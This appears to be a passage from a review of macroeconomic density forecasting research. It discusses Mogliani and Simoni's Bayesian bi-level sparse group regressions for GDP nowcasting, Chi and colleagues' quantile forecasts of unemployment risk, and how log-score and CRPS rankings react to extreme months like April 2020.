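The sparse-group lasso of Babii and colleagues produces point forecasts. Mogliani and Simoni (2024), in *Bayesian Bi-level Sparse Group Regressions for Macroeconomic Density Forecasting*, developed a Bayesian relative that produces densities directly. Both methods group the coefficients of each monthly series. In the Bayesian version, one spike-and-slab prior governs whether a series enters the model, and another governs which of its coefficients are zero. The forecast density averages over the posterior draws, so it includes uncertainty about both choices.

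They nowcast quarterly US GDP growth from 2013 to 2022 with 122 monthly FRED-MD series, always estimating on the latest 132 quarters. The errors could have changing variance, fat tails and occasional outliers. Mogliani and Simoni fitted the model in two ways, on all the series together and on each of the eight FRED-MD categories separately, and then combined the density forecasts from different specifications. The table gives the CRPS relative to an autoregression with one lag, so lower is better:

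| Method | End of the quarter | One month earlier | Two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level sparse prior, all series together | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian sparse-group lasso, all series together | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Two-level sparse prior, eight categories combined | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian sparse-group lasso, eight categories combined | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The two-level prior reduced the CRPS by 22 to 31 per cent, and the gains were statistically significant. It clearly beat the Bayesian sparse-group lasso when all the series were in one model, but its advantage was smaller when the forecasts from the eight categories were combined. This is good evidence that the form of sparsity matters. The results provide little evidence on whether sparse models forecast better than dense ones, because the comparison includes no ridge regression, factor model or other dense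 competitor.

The result also rests on only 40 quarters, including two extreme ones in the pandemic. GDP fell at an annual rate of about 30 per cent in the second quarter of 2020 and rose at a similar rate in the third. In an ordinary quarter, a good bell-curve forecast with a standard deviation of two points has an average CRPS of about 1.1, which adds up to about 43 over 38 quarters. An autoregression that missed both pandemic quarters by 30 points would add roughly 60 to its total. The test also used revised data and ignored publication delays.

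In simulations, the advantage can vanish when more predictors matter. With 200 observations, 300 candidate predictors and a strong overall signal, the two-level prior had a relative CRPS of 0.71 or less when one predictor mattered, about 0.74 when five did, and 1.00, no better than the autoregression, when ten did. Mogliani and Simoni fitted the separate models for the eight categories because accuracy deteriorated in simulations like these, but on the real data neither way of using the series was clearly better.

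### Unemployment risk one month ahead

Vector autoregressions start from a model of the whole distribution, whereas in a quantile forecast a predictor can affect the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment without affecting the forecast for a typical month. Chi and colleagues used quantile forecasts for the monthly change in the US unemployment rate, with the same seven quantiles and FRED-MD predictors as for industrial production.

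They compared three degrees of shrinkage. With full shrinkage, every predictor drops out and the quantiles no longer respond to the state of the economy. With no shrinkage, the model has far too many coefficients for the available months and fits noise. They chose the middle degree by pinball loss in the validation years and conclude that shrinkage is essential for forecasting risk.

Chi and colleagues' main model is a neural network whose units pass positive inputs on unchanged and multiply negative ones by a slope. If the slope is one, the network is a penalized linear quantile regression. They chose the slope on the validation years, with one among the candidates, and then compared the chosen network with the linear version. The two models' one-month-ahead forecasts were nearly identical.

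That differs from Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, who found large gains from nonlinear methods, though those gains were greatest at long horizons and in turbulent periods. The design also varies only the amount of shrinkage and does not compare a lasso penalty with a ridge penalty. The results therefore support using many predictors with shrinkage, but a sparse quantile regression might do as well.

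### How point and density rankings differ, and why a few dates matter

Density scores separate methods more sharply than squared errors do. Hauzenberger and colleagues computed model confidence sets for 33 models, as Smeekes and Wijler did for theirs. For point forecasts one quarter ahead, the sets included 29 models for GDP and 26 for the policy rate. By log score, according to the preprint, they included 12 for GDP and only three for the policy rate. For inflation, they included 32 on either measure. In the six-dataset study by Giannone and colleagues, the methods ranked in much the same order for point and density forecasts.

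Part of this sharpness comes from the log score's sensitivity to extreme outcomes. In April 2020 the US unemployment rate rose by 10.4 percentage points, from 4.4 to 14.8 per cent. Take two bell-curve forecasts of the monthly change, both centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 0.20 points and the other with 0.25. Suppose that the narrower one is exactly right in ordinary months. The two measures treat April 2020 very differently:

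| Measure | Narrow forecast's average lead in an ordinary month | Wide forecast's lead in April 2020 | Ordinary months needed to make up for April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.043 | 487 | About 11,300 |
| CRPS | 0.0016 | 0.028 | 18 |

The narrow forecast would need 940 years of ordinary months to regain the lead in log score. Both forecasts gave April 2020 almost no probability, so the ranking does not reflect foresight. If both had used a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and kept their respective scales, the gap in April 2020 would have been about 0.9 log points. Fat tails and changing variances therefore matter more for a log-score ranking in such a month than the choice between lasso and ridge regression.

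None of the three vector autoregression tests with log scores covers the collapse in output in the spring of 2020. The evaluation periods end in 2017 for Huber and colleagues, in 2018 for Hauzenberger and colleagues, and in the first quarter of 2020 for Gruber and Kastner. In all three, the 2008 crisis was the most extreme event, and it changed the rankings. A sparsified model whose forecast densities were too narrow in 2008 might have scored far worse in the spring of 2020.

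The 2008 results do not depend entirely on the log score, however, since Hauzenberger and colleagues found qualitatively similar results with the CRPS. A chart of cumulative scores helps in judging such cases because it shows whether a model's advantage came from many small gains or from one or two quarters.
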